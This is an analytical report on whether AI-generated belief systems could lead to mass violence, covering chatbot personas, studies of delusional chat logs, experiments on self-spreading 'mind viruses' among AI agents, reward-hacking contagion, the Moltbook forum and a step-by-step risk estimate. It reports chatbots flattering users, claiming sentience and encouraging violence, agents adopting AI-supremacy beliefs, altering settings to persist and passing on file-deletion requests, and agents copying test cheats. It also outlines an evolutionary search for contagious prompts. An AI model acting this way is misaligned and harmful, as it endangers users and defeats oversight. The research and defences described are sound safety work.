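Lopez's sample included only people who had posted in public. It left out people who had similar conversations and told nobody, and those who lost interest after an evening. Believers therefore probably preach less often than the sample suggests, and it cannot be used to estimate how often a long conversation produces such a persona. Lopez agreed that the subject needed more rigorous research, including interviews.

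Her choice of the word "parasitic" was more controversial. Lopez used it for relationships with a persona that harmed the user, and judged that most did, mainly because the chatbot reinforced false beliefs. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, nostalgebraist, objected that the post said very little about what users believed. He argued that if they thought a sentient being needed their help, they were choosing to post on its behalf out of misguided altruism. He compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as an odd kind of text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

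Lopez replied that good motives and consent don't rule out parasitism, since an ant infected with a fungus that controls its behaviour might feel happy too. She thought most users took spiralism at least somewhat seriously and acted partly out of an inflated sense of importance that the AI had given them. Others in the discussion thought the self-importance usually came first and the chatbot only strengthened it. Lopez said she had tried to write that most cases were harmless but couldn't do so honestly. But when another reader asked for data, she conceded she might have overstated the harm and changed the post to say that most cases seemed parasitic to her.

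On violence, nostalgebraist's objection is the more useful of the two positions. Believers' behavior depends on what the doctrine claims and whether they accept it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is suffering has a reason to campaign on its behalf, but would need further beliefs before attacking anyone, such as that its makers are torturers who deserve to die.

Some users may only have been role-playing. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critique on a personal blog, describes something between play and deception, in which the user and the persona make up a story that flatters them both. But Lopez had seen people go from casual use of ChatGPT to constant posting within a couple of weeks, and some were upset to find strangers publishing what they thought were their own discoveries, which would have bothered role players less. One reader who set out to study the personas reported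 spending April to late June in a trance-like state, hardly eating and feeling invincible.

The blog's critique also offers a simpler explanation for why unrelated users' chatbots wrote about the same themes. Language models learn from largely the same text, and users copied one another. Models trained after April 2025 may even have learned the themes from spiralist posts. TechRepublic reported that Lopez has since produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024. The themes were therefore available before the movement existed, possibly from older mystical writing and science fiction. However, Lopez was trying to bring the behaviour out, so asking older models neutral questions, as the critique had proposed, would be a better test.

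### What the analogy predicts

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay responding to Lopez, takes the parasite comparison literally and derives testable predictions from it. It treats the persona as a symptom and the parasite as the pattern of ideas that gets people and models to reproduce it, which is close to what Dawkins meant by a meme. A persona could therefore be kind and peaceful while the pattern behind it did harm.

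A parasite that disables its host too early loses the chance to spread. The essay argues that the harm a pattern does to its users should therefore depend on how the pattern spreads.

| Route | Predicted harm to the user | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with one user | Low | The user has to keep coming back |
| Posts that recruit other users | Higher | The user has to function only long enough to post |
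| Text that future models learn from | Potentially highest | Nothing depends on the user after the upload |
| Messages between AI systems | Unclear | The pattern can spread however people fare |

If natural selection is at work, distinct variants should appear within about a year, each suited to one of these routes. Features that help a pattern spread, such as demands for AI rights, should persist, while decorative ones, such as spirals, should change. If AI companies tried to suppress the personas, subtler ones should emerge within months. The essay also predicts many mild cases of harm and a few severe ones, with fewer in between.

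The essay said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Accounts by TechRepublic and Brinsa from August and September 2026 describe familiar themes and a decline, and do not mention separate variants. So far, the evidence is against the essay's prediction, though the essay also said that variants would take longer to appear if few people were affected.

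There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with parasites. Ideas can combine far more freely than a parasite's genes can. AI companies replace their models every few months and can change the conditions in which a persona arises, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o. One reader of *Persona Parasitology* doubted that the personas evolve in a Darwinian way at all. The best-documented severe harm has also come from long private relationships, where the analogy predicts the least harm. But natural selection can make a pattern milder only if the pattern spreads, and most private delusions don't, so this evidence contradicts the analogy less than it seems to.

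### Nineteen people's chat logs

Lopez could see only what users chose to publish. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied private chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers labelled the messages using 28 categories of behaviour, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient.

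More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or agreed too readily, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. A typical reply rephrased and expanded on what the user had said, and told them that they were unique and their ideas had grand implications. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person and expressed affection for it, and 15 expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

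Romantic messages also predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. This doesn't prove that romance kept people talking, since the most attached users might have continued anyway. Brinsa describes a second Stanford paper, which modelled how delusions develop in such conversations. Users tended to introduce delusions in short bursts, and chatbots kept them going for much longer. The strongest influence was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written.

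Participants expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. Chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases, and encouraged or helped with the violent thoughts in 33.3%. They did better with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged self-harm in 9.9%.

But these percentages don't apply to ordinary users, because Moore and colleagues chose people who had already come to harm. The violent messages also came from very few people, so one or two users could strongly affect the result. The logs show how a chatbot can sustain a delusion, but not how often this happens.

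They also suggest why such delusions rarely become movements. Traditional religions usually have one prophet and many followers, but a flattering chatbot treats each user as a prophet. A person who has been told by a chatbot that they alone made a great discovery has little reason to follow someone else who was told the same thing.

### Truth Terminal and its cryptocurrency

An earlier AI religion attracted far more money than spiralism. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other, and in one conversation they invented a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. Ayrey wrote a paper about it with Claude's help. He later trained another model partly on such conversations and gave it an X account called Truth Terminal, where it kept promoting the mock religion.

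In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency named after the mock religion. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and within weeks speculators had pushed its total value above $1 billion. It later lost most of that value. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) summarised a newsletter article, apparently about this case, that described a "self-generated AI religion" with devotees and its own traded token.

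"Self-generated" overstates the AI's role. The models invented the religion and wrote a steady stream of strange, funny posts about it, but Ayrey arranged the original conversations, chose the training material and supervised the account. A stranger created the coin, and its billion-dollar value came from speculators, who only needed to believe that they could soon sell it for more. Joke cryptocurrencies with no AI behind them, such as Dogecoin, had already reached much higher values, so the coin's price isn't evidence that buyers believed in the religion.

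Unlike spiralists, the coin's owners had a financial reason to recruit, because each new buyer helped push up the price. But people who join to make money are likely to leave when they start losing it, and they have little reason to risk prison for a joke. A reader of Lopez's post listed Truth Terminal among spiralism's possible ancestors, along with LaMDA, the chatbot that Blake Lemoine thought was sentient.

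### As many followers as Aum Shinrikyo

The table compares the two belief systems with the five steps that an AI-made ideology would have to complete to cause a catastrophe.

| Step | Spiralism | Truth Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that spreads | Written mostly by chatbots, but apparently dependent on GPT-4o for new followers | Invented by AI, then spread by people with coins to sell |
| Persuasion | Strong and lasting for some users | Hardly needed |
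| Violent or destructive action | None by followers as a group | None |
| Reach | Perhaps 10,000 cases, with few readers | Wide, but brief |
| Catastrophic harm | None | None |

Spiralism went furthest on the persuasion step. Some users devoted months to it, far more than anyone did in the experiments on AI persuasion, without a human preacher or friends who already believed. This weakens the argument that people adopt demanding beliefs only after watching others make sacrifices for those beliefs. However, these users were perhaps one in 80,000 of all ChatGPT users, and many were already interested in mysticism.

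Followers also acted, but peacefully, by posting, building websites and asking a company to bring back a product. No one is known to have organised violence in the name of spiralism. The people whom chatbots have drawn towards violence acted alone and on beliefs mostly about themselves. They include Jonathan Gavalas, at Miami airport, and a man in Northern Ireland who armed himself because a Grok character had reportedly told him that killers were coming.

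If the estimate of 10,000 is right, spiralism had about as many followers as Aum Shinrikyo had in Japan before it attacked the Tokyo subway. But Aum's members lived together and had a leader who could give them orders, while spiralists mostly lived apart and followed their own chatbots. Nobody could have ordered them to do anything. Spiralism stayed harmless because it lacked a violent aim and an organisation that could have carried one out, rather than because it had too few followers.

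Lopez warns that the next AI to do something like this could be obsessed with "something much worse than spirals". This fear is reasonable because one update to a popular chatbot seems to have produced thousands of cases within months, and their content could have been different. However, a hostile version would vary from user to user if personas kept adapting to their users as the anti-spiralist ones did. Someone who feared immigrants and someone who feared the government would probably hear different stories about the enemy, but an organised movement would need its members to agree on whom to attack.

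## Whether harmful beliefs can spread among AI agents

Spiralism spread through people, who posted what their chatbots wrote, but AI agents can message each other directly. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that this could remove an old limit on how harmful a belief can become.

### A prophecy that ruined its believers

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now South Africa, reported a vision that if her people slaughtered their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would return with better animals and drive out the British colonisers. A disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. According to Kulveit, believers killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. The survivors had to ask the colonisers for help.

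As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody holds the belief today, because it ruined the community that carried it. The same limit applies to germs and parasites that disable their hosts too soon. He argues that, among ideologies that last, the worst direct their violence at outsiders. A doctrine that leads one group to kill another can leave its believers alive to spread it.

But this limit protects only a germ's main host. A virus that lives mostly in bats can be very deadly to humans and still spread among bats. Kulveit argues that humans would be in the same position if ideas began to spread mainly from one AI to another, because a belief could then be ruinous for people and still spread among AIs.

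One reader of the essay objected that the Xhosa now number more than 9 million, so their history is a poor guide to extinction. The same reader said the argument wrongly implies that most of the world's ideas would have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, since those ideas have always spread without Xhosa believers. Another reader said that an idea that doesn't depend on people should have no tendency to help or harm them.

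These objections narrow the argument but don't refute it. Removing the limit makes extremely harmful beliefs possible, but something else would have to make them likely, such as competition between machines and people for electricity or land. The limit also never protected people very well. It did not help the victims of doctrines that directed violence at outsiders, and tens of thousands of believers in the Xhosa prophecy died before people stopped believing it.

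### Culture without human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains more fully why culture has mostly served people reasonably well. Useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, help the communities that adopt them, and those communities then pass the ideas on. Ideas that badly damage a community tend to disappear when it loses out to its rivals. Both tendencies depend on humans remembering and copying ideas. The printing press changed how ideas travelled, but people still wrote the books and decided which ones to read. AI could do both, and ideas that are easy for machines to process and repeat would then have an advantage, whatever their effect on people.

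They also expect cultural change to speed up. AI could produce and test new versions of a conspiracy theory or an absolutist morality faster than societies learn to resist them.

Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, readily adopts the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit adds a case from May 2024, when Google's AI advised people to put glue in their pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article for how much glue to use. In both cases people did much of the copying, so neither is an example of culture that doesn't need humans.

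Kulveit thinks most harmful beliefs are more likely to persuade people to put their resources into spreading them through AI than to resemble the Xhosa prophecy. One of his examples is *AI successionism*, the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs. People who build AI may fear that it will end badly but also want to be on the right side of history. Part of successionism's appeal may be that it eases this tension by letting them see the replacement of humanity as progress. Chatbots could strengthen this view without arguing for it, because many of the personas that users shared in 2025 talked about partnership between humans and AI or about AI rights.

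We should be somewhat suspicious of this explanation, because almost any belief looks like wishful thinking to its opponents. A successionist could reply that people fear AI because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret. Neither explanation shows which belief is true, or why most of the people who hold it do so. So far, successionism is a human belief that people spread among themselves, and it has no known record of violence. It would be most dangerous among the few people who decide how much control to give AI, who would not need a mass movement to act on it.

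### How a machine's belief could harm people

A belief that only AI agents hold does no harm until it affects something people need. Agents could try to convert people, but they would have to win their attention and trust, like any other propagandist. They could also act on the belief themselves, through the accounts and software their owners had connected them to.

Agents also depend on people for now, because they run on computers that companies own, power and repair. A belief that led agents to wipe out humanity today would soon destroy the agents that held it. The limit that ended the Xhosa prophecy therefore still applies to human extinction, although it would weaken if machines could run power stations and chip factories without human help. It protects much less against smaller disasters, because agents could cause thousands of deaths and keep running as long as nobody traced the deaths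 to them.

Another reader pointed out that many of Kulveit's scenarios leave elections, police and property rights in place. In those scenarios, someone who gives their savings to an AI-made cause has made a bad choice, but nobody has overthrown the government. Kulveit had already argued in his essay that political power is little help to people whose wishes have been captured. He writes that the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle if they had held a vote.

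### Six programmers and a love of whales

The argument assumes that agents can convert one another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two settings. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic, looked for "mind viruses", which are ideas that make agents pass them on.

In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth had instructions to hold a certain belief and spread it, and could only send messages. The researchers tried two fairly harmless causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the dominance of a single country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

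The researchers found effective instructions with a simple form of artificial evolution. A language model rewrote a set of candidates, the researchers scored each version by how well it spread, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. The need for a human audience makes this kind of search impractical for inciting violence among people, but tests on agents don't require one.

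An agent might discuss a belief politely without adopting it, so the researchers checked its private memory file. At the end of each run, the agents learned that everything except this file was about to be erased and that they had one last chance to add to it. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the belief, counted as an infection.

The harmless causes spread on almost every model. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. AI supremacy spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. It probably failed on the last three because developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a harmful belief has to overcome that training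 in every new agent.

Where belief in AI supremacy did spread, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash abandoned their programming tasks, wrote files promoting the belief and altered their computer's settings so that the belief would persist. They often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not joined. Truly harmful acts were rare, and only one of 20 runs had an agent go as far as sending a command to the system that hosted its computer. When the first agent could contact only one other, that second agent usually failed to pass the beliefs on to the rest.

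### What survives ten hops

The second setting was a chain, like the experiments in which people retell a story. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost all memory of the conversation. Only the files on their computers remained, including a file of standing instructions that each agent could edit. Each newly infected agent then met agents that had never seen the message, and the chain continued for up to ten steps, or "hops".

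Most of the beliefs from the programming project did poorly in the chain. Some died out immediately, and others survived all ten hops but left agents with little of the original ideology. So Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a new search on the chain. They tested each agent's beliefs with questions that a believer would answer differently from other agents, and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

Some of the new messages kept most of their ideology for ten hops. Others spread just as well while losing theirs. A message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer system. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as a real mind. The agents' default instructions to be helpful also began to appear in the messages.

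The beliefs drifted, much as stories do, because agents restated the message in their own words and made it more acceptable. The versions that lasted were mostly ones that agents copied exactly. When agents passed on a harmful ideology, it was often in a milder version. This is evidence against the fear that selection among machines would make beliefs steadily more vicious, at least for models with ordinary safety training.

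Requests for agents to take an action spread more reliably than ideologies. The four requests tested ranged from leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files or running an unknown program. All four spread steadily on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Haiku had resisted the harmful ideologies. The messages that spread made the action look beneficial. An agent that would never join a violent cause might therefore still do damage without recognising it, and a person who wanted to cause harm through agents would have little reason to use an ideology.

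### Why two meetings can be enough

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a simple rule for when a mind virus grows. If an infected agent has a probability *p* of infecting each new agent it meets, the virus grows when

number of new agents met > 1 ÷ *p*

This is the reproduction number in another form, because an agent infects *p* others per meeting on average. The table applies the rule to their results for the four actions. The results depended heavily on whether an agent had saved the message in its standing instructions, which it saw whenever it started up, or in another file.

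| Where the agent saved the message | Chance of infecting a new agent | 1 ÷ *p* | Reproduction number with two meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 55% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Another file | 17% | 5.9 | 0.34 |

An agent needs to meet only two others for the virus to grow if the message is in its standing instructions, but six if the message is in another file, usually because the agent never mentions the message again.

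The rule also gives the share of agents that must be immune for the virus to die out. If each agent meets two others and the reproduction number is 1.1, making a random 10% of agents immune lowers it to 0.99, which is enough. If each agent meets ten others, the reproduction number is 5.5, and about 82% of agents must be immune. Networks where agents have more contacts are therefore much harder to protect. In real networks, some agents would have far more contacts than others.

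### A one-paragraph defence

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the agents' instructions warning them about ideas that promote their own spread, and the four action messages almost completely stopped spreading. The researchers then repeated the search, looking for messages that could spread despite the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts, no message had got past the first new agent. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its instructions.

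This test used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and a basic search. The warning worked because every successful message had to contain an open request to be passed on, which made it easy to recognise. A subtler message might influence agents without such a request, and one that got a model to ignore its instructions would also bypass the warning.

Some models hardly needed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the four actions. Even when the researchers put the message in an agent's own instructions, the agent deleted the message and warned the other agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the programming project, was about as susceptible to the actions as Haiku, so more capable models were not always safer. Agents with work to do spread the messages less than idle ones, mostly because they got distracted and forgot.

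The experiments also help explain why the spiralist personas sounded so alike. Messages from the search were full of language about consciousness, memory and resonance, and most of this language was there before any selection. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of newly written messages and 99% of successful ones, while resonance appeared in 29% of new messages and 22% of successful ones. Language models seem to associate these themes with spreading an idea. Removing them generally made the messages somewhat less contagious, especially the harmful ones, but some still spread well.

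The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Creating one takes considerable effort, and a virus that works on one model may fail on another. On a forum where every agent can read every post, an attacker could post the message thousands of times instead of relying on agents to spread it. A self-spreading message would be more useful inside a large organisation, where outsiders can contact only a few agents and a message must pass through several others to reach the ones with valuable permissions.

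### Cheating by example

An agent can also influence others without trying to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they would copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules required agents to report the faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it.

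Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Because these teams produced their own records, the two groups may have differed in other ways. But when Vaid deliberately planted one cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%.

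Rejecting cheats had only a limited effect on whether agents copied them. When an AI reviewer had turned down nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw one still copied it. One reason may be that the record showed agents how to pass the test, as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. Every honest program failed the test, but the cheat passed.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, but no labels showed which work the system had accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

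But the cheating stopped when the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 of them followed the rules. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that had not (70% compared with 32%). The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An ideology has to shape what its holders do in new situations, and this habit mostly did not carry over beyond the conversation where it started.

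Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most of the experiments, including those on networks, used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 94% and 44% figures don't describe agents in general.

Vaid's findings are in one way more worrying than those on mind viruses. The cheating agents didn't ask others to copy them, so a warning about ideas that come with a request to pass them on might not help. Bad conduct could spread through a company's agents simply because it worked and the system approved it. But the agents copied a shortcut on a programming test, and nobody has shown that they would copy serious violence or sabotage as readily.

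### Moltbook and the church of the lobster

The largest test outside a laboratory began in late January 2026 with Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. Its imagery came from lobsters and other crustaceans, which shed their shells as they grow. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), the religion had five tenets and treated consciousness as a kind of moulting.

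*Agents in the Wild* counted 50 communities about religion on Moltbook. The one for Crustafarianism had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers, although the religion made headlines around the world. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents on the site.

It is also doubtful how much of this the agents did by themselves. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to find out. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a regular schedule, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a human owner who tells it to post will disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

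standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent whose gaps between posts average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of independence and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% seemed independent and 54.8% seemed human-influenced. None of the six topics that attracted the most attention, including Crustafarianism and the manifestos, began with a clearly independent agent.

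The percentages are rough. Li did not know for any agent whether its owner had prompted it or left it alone, and 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown that followed a security breach and required owners to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention. But over the next few days the share classified as independent rose to 47.9%. Li attributes this to agents with regular timing not needing to be reconnected, which conflicts with the premise that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

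Other evidence for human involvement doesn't depend on timing. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people owned the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let anyone post as any agent. Crustafarianism's share of posts fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% after it, and the share of anti-human content fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. Li takes this as a sign that people had been sustaining these topics, although the novelty may have worn off. Li also thinks the absurd style of the religion's founding post suggests a human wrote it. This is weak evidence, since two copies of Claude had already invented an equally absurd religion for Truth Terminal. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) leaves open whether the religious language came from the agents' prompts, from agents influencing one another, or from both.

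There is little sign that agents converted each other to the religion, whoever started it. On Moltbook, 93.8% of the comments in Li's data replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned a comment only about 1% of the time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part hardly changed what agents wrote, and that no agent or shared reference kept its influence for long, which makes it hard to spread a belief there.

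Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook for mind viruses. They looked at about 700,000 posts and, after removing one large spam campaign, found roughly 2,000, by about 400 authors, that tried to make other agents spread something. In almost every case a few accounts did nearly all the posting, and everyone else stopped when those accounts did. The search that had worked in the chain failed completely on a copy of the site that the researchers had built. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and the other posts diluted the message.

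Crustafarianism was the only partial exception, because other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. It also came with a program that replaced an agent's standing instructions with the religion's own, so an agent that installed it didn't need to be persuaded. But agents other than the promoter shared the program in fewer than ten posts.

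## Estimating the risk step by step

Each link between an AI-written text and mass killing has its own evidence, and an estimate of the risk has to combine them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt a way of doing this from older industries such as nuclear power. They divide a danger into scenarios, such as one type of attacker going after one type of target, and calculate the risk of each as

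risk = how often someone starts the sequence × chance that every step succeeds × harm if it does

Experts estimate these numbers first for a world with little or no AI and then for a world with AI, and the difference is AI's contribution. They give a most likely value and a range for each number, and a computer combines many random draws from the ranges. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. They intend it to cover harmful manipulation too, but not harms that build up through long chains of side effects, such as disruption of the job market.

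### From 100 million users to 500 attackers

Suppose that a popular chatbot starts to promote a violent doctrine, whether by accident or because its owner wants it to. It reaches 100 million people, 5% of them have long conversations about the doctrine, 10% of those adopt it, and 1 in 1,000 adopters acts on it violently:

100,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 500 attackers

Adopters may also recruit other people. If each adopter recruits an average of 0.9 others, the total number of adopters is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, times the number the chatbot converted. The 500,000 first adopters become 5 million, and the 500 attackers become 5,000.

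Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a violent doctrine, so all five are assumptions. The table compares them with the nearest evidence.

| Input | Value | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100 million | Assumed | ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users |
| Share who have long conversations | 5% | Assumed | 0.88% of people who saw a paid invitation to talk to a political chatbot wrote at least two messages |
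| Share of those who adopt the doctrine | 10% | Assumed | About 1 in 80,000 ChatGPT users took up spiralism |
| Share of adopters who act | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed | Perhaps 1 in 100 people who approved of suicide bombing took part in jihadist action |
| Reproduction number | 0.9 | Assumed | Perhaps below 0.5 for spiralism |

The adoption figure is probably much too high. In the example, the chatbot converts 1 in 200 of the people it reaches, which is 400 times the rate for spiralism, and spiralism didn't call for violence. At spiralism's rate, 100 million users would include 1,250 adopters, and about one of them would act.

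### Which input matters most

Doubling any of the first four inputs doubles the number of attackers, so the most uncertain inputs matter most. The next table starts from the estimate of 5,000 attackers and changes one input at a time. The low and high values are also assumptions.

| Input | Low value | Attackers | High value | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 500 | 1 billion | 50,000 |
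| Share who have long conversations | 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Share of those who adopt the doctrine | 1 in 4,000 | 13 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Share of adopters who act | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 |
| Reproduction number | 0.3 | 714 | 0.99 | 50,000 |

The share of adopters who act changes the estimate most, by a factor of 1,000, followed by the share of people who adopt the doctrine, by a factor of 800. Murray and colleagues recommend using this kind of comparison to decide what to study. On that basis, studying what share of members in real movements act would probably improve the estimate more than another experiment on how well chatbots argue.

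Small changes in the reproduction number matter most when it is near 1. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of attackers by ten. But growth near 1 is slow. Half of the eventual adopters have joined after six rounds of recruitment at 0.9, and after 68 rounds at 0.99. If a round lasts a month, 68 rounds take more than five years, long enough for the company to replace the chatbot several times.

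The expected number of attackers ranges from far below one, with every input at its low value, to 40 million, with every input at its high value. In the high case, there are 4 billion believers, about half of humanity. This range is too wide to use as a forecast, but the calculation helps show what would have to be true for an AI-made doctrine to kill 10 million people. Judging by history, it could do so in three ways: through very many killers, a very destructive weapon, or control of a state.

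### Two to four million killers

The Rwandan genocide is the best case for estimating how many people it takes to kill on a huge scale without advanced weapons. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, worked out the number of killers from his interviews with convicted prisoners. He asked how many people had joined their attack and how many cellules, the smallest administrative units, those people came from. The average was 22 people per cellule. He judged that the genocide had taken place in about 5,852 cellules, which gave

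22 × 5,852 ≈ 129,000 people

Straus raised this figure because the attacking groups changed from day to day, and added 10,000 members of the army and other armed forces. He then reduced the total slightly to account for areas that had few Tutsis or that rebels quickly captured. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 7–8% of Hutu adults of working age.

Several of these adjustments were informed guesses, but later evidence supports the result. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matched records from about 1.6 million trials in Rwanda's community courts to count people rather than cases, and found that the courts had convicted about 229,000 to 234,000 people of violent offences. Yanagizawa-Drott's study of hate radio used a figure of about 510,000, which Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues describe as a count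 of participations.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. *How Many Died in Rwanda?* (Verpoorten, 2020) bases its estimate on how many Tutsis lived in the country beforehand and how many survived. The 1991 census put Tutsis at 8.4% of the population, but some had registered as Hutus to avoid discrimination. Local records, which were harder to falsify, put them at 10.6%. Using the local figure and assuming 150,000 to 250,000 survivors, Verpoorten estimates that 562,000 to 662,000 Tutsis died. Published estimates often range more widely, from at least 500,000 to about 800,000, the figure the economist Rogall uses.

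Combining the range of 500,000 to 800,000 deaths with Straus's estimate gives between 2.4 and 4.6 deaths per perpetrator. At those rates, killing 10 million people would take

10,000,000 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 2.2 million perpetrators

at the least, and about 4.2 million at the most. The 5,000 attackers in the worked example are several hundred times too few. If only 1 in 1,000 believers acted, the doctrine would need at least 2.2 billion believers. If people took part at the Rwandan rate of 7–8%, a population of roughly 28 to 60 million adults would be enough. But Rwandans took part at that rate when officials and militias were organising the killing, and many of them may not have believed in any doctrine.

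Scaling up from Rwanda is also risky because the killers differed greatly in how many people they killed. Human Rights Watch warns that no simple formula connects the number of killers with the number of victims, since one soldier with a machine gun may have killed hundreds while a group with clubs killed one person. The prisoners Straus interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. He used this figure to illustrate how a tenth of the perpetrators, mainly soldiers, militia members and unusually zealous civilians, could have been responsible for three-quarters of 500,000 deaths. At that rate, about 19 deaths each, about 530,000 such people could kill 10 million. Even this smaller force would be the size of an army and would need an army's weapons and freedom of movement.

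If the 5,000 attackers were as deadly as the average Rwandan perpetrator, they would kill roughly 12,000 to 23,000 people, which counts as severe harm. They would probably kill far fewer in a peaceful country with a working police force. In the five known cases where a chatbot apparently encouraged or helped an attacker, the attackers killed one other person in total. At that rate, 5,000 attackers would kill 1,000 people, though five cases are far too few for a reliable average.

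### Aum Shinrikyo's money and its failures

A small group could kill 10 million people only with an exceptionally destructive weapon. Few groups have been better placed to get one than Aum Shinrikyo. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Olson (1999) estimates that the sect had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide and reports that one of its leaders valued its assets at about $1.5 billion in 1995. It owned a computer business and a chain of restaurants, recruited young scientists and engineers, and paid for access to senior officials in Russia. Its leader and more than 20 followers had earlier run for parliament and lost. Some Japanese analysts think this defeat led him to seek weapons of mass destruction.

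The sect attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and none caused reported injuries. Olson thinks it may have lacked the right materials or expertise, and notes that it had trouble recruiting biologists. One attack failed because a member decided not to load the devices. Its chemical attacks killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 in Tokyo the next year, but an accident had already put its main chemical plant out of use. A catastrophe would require almost half a million times as many deaths as those two attacks caused.

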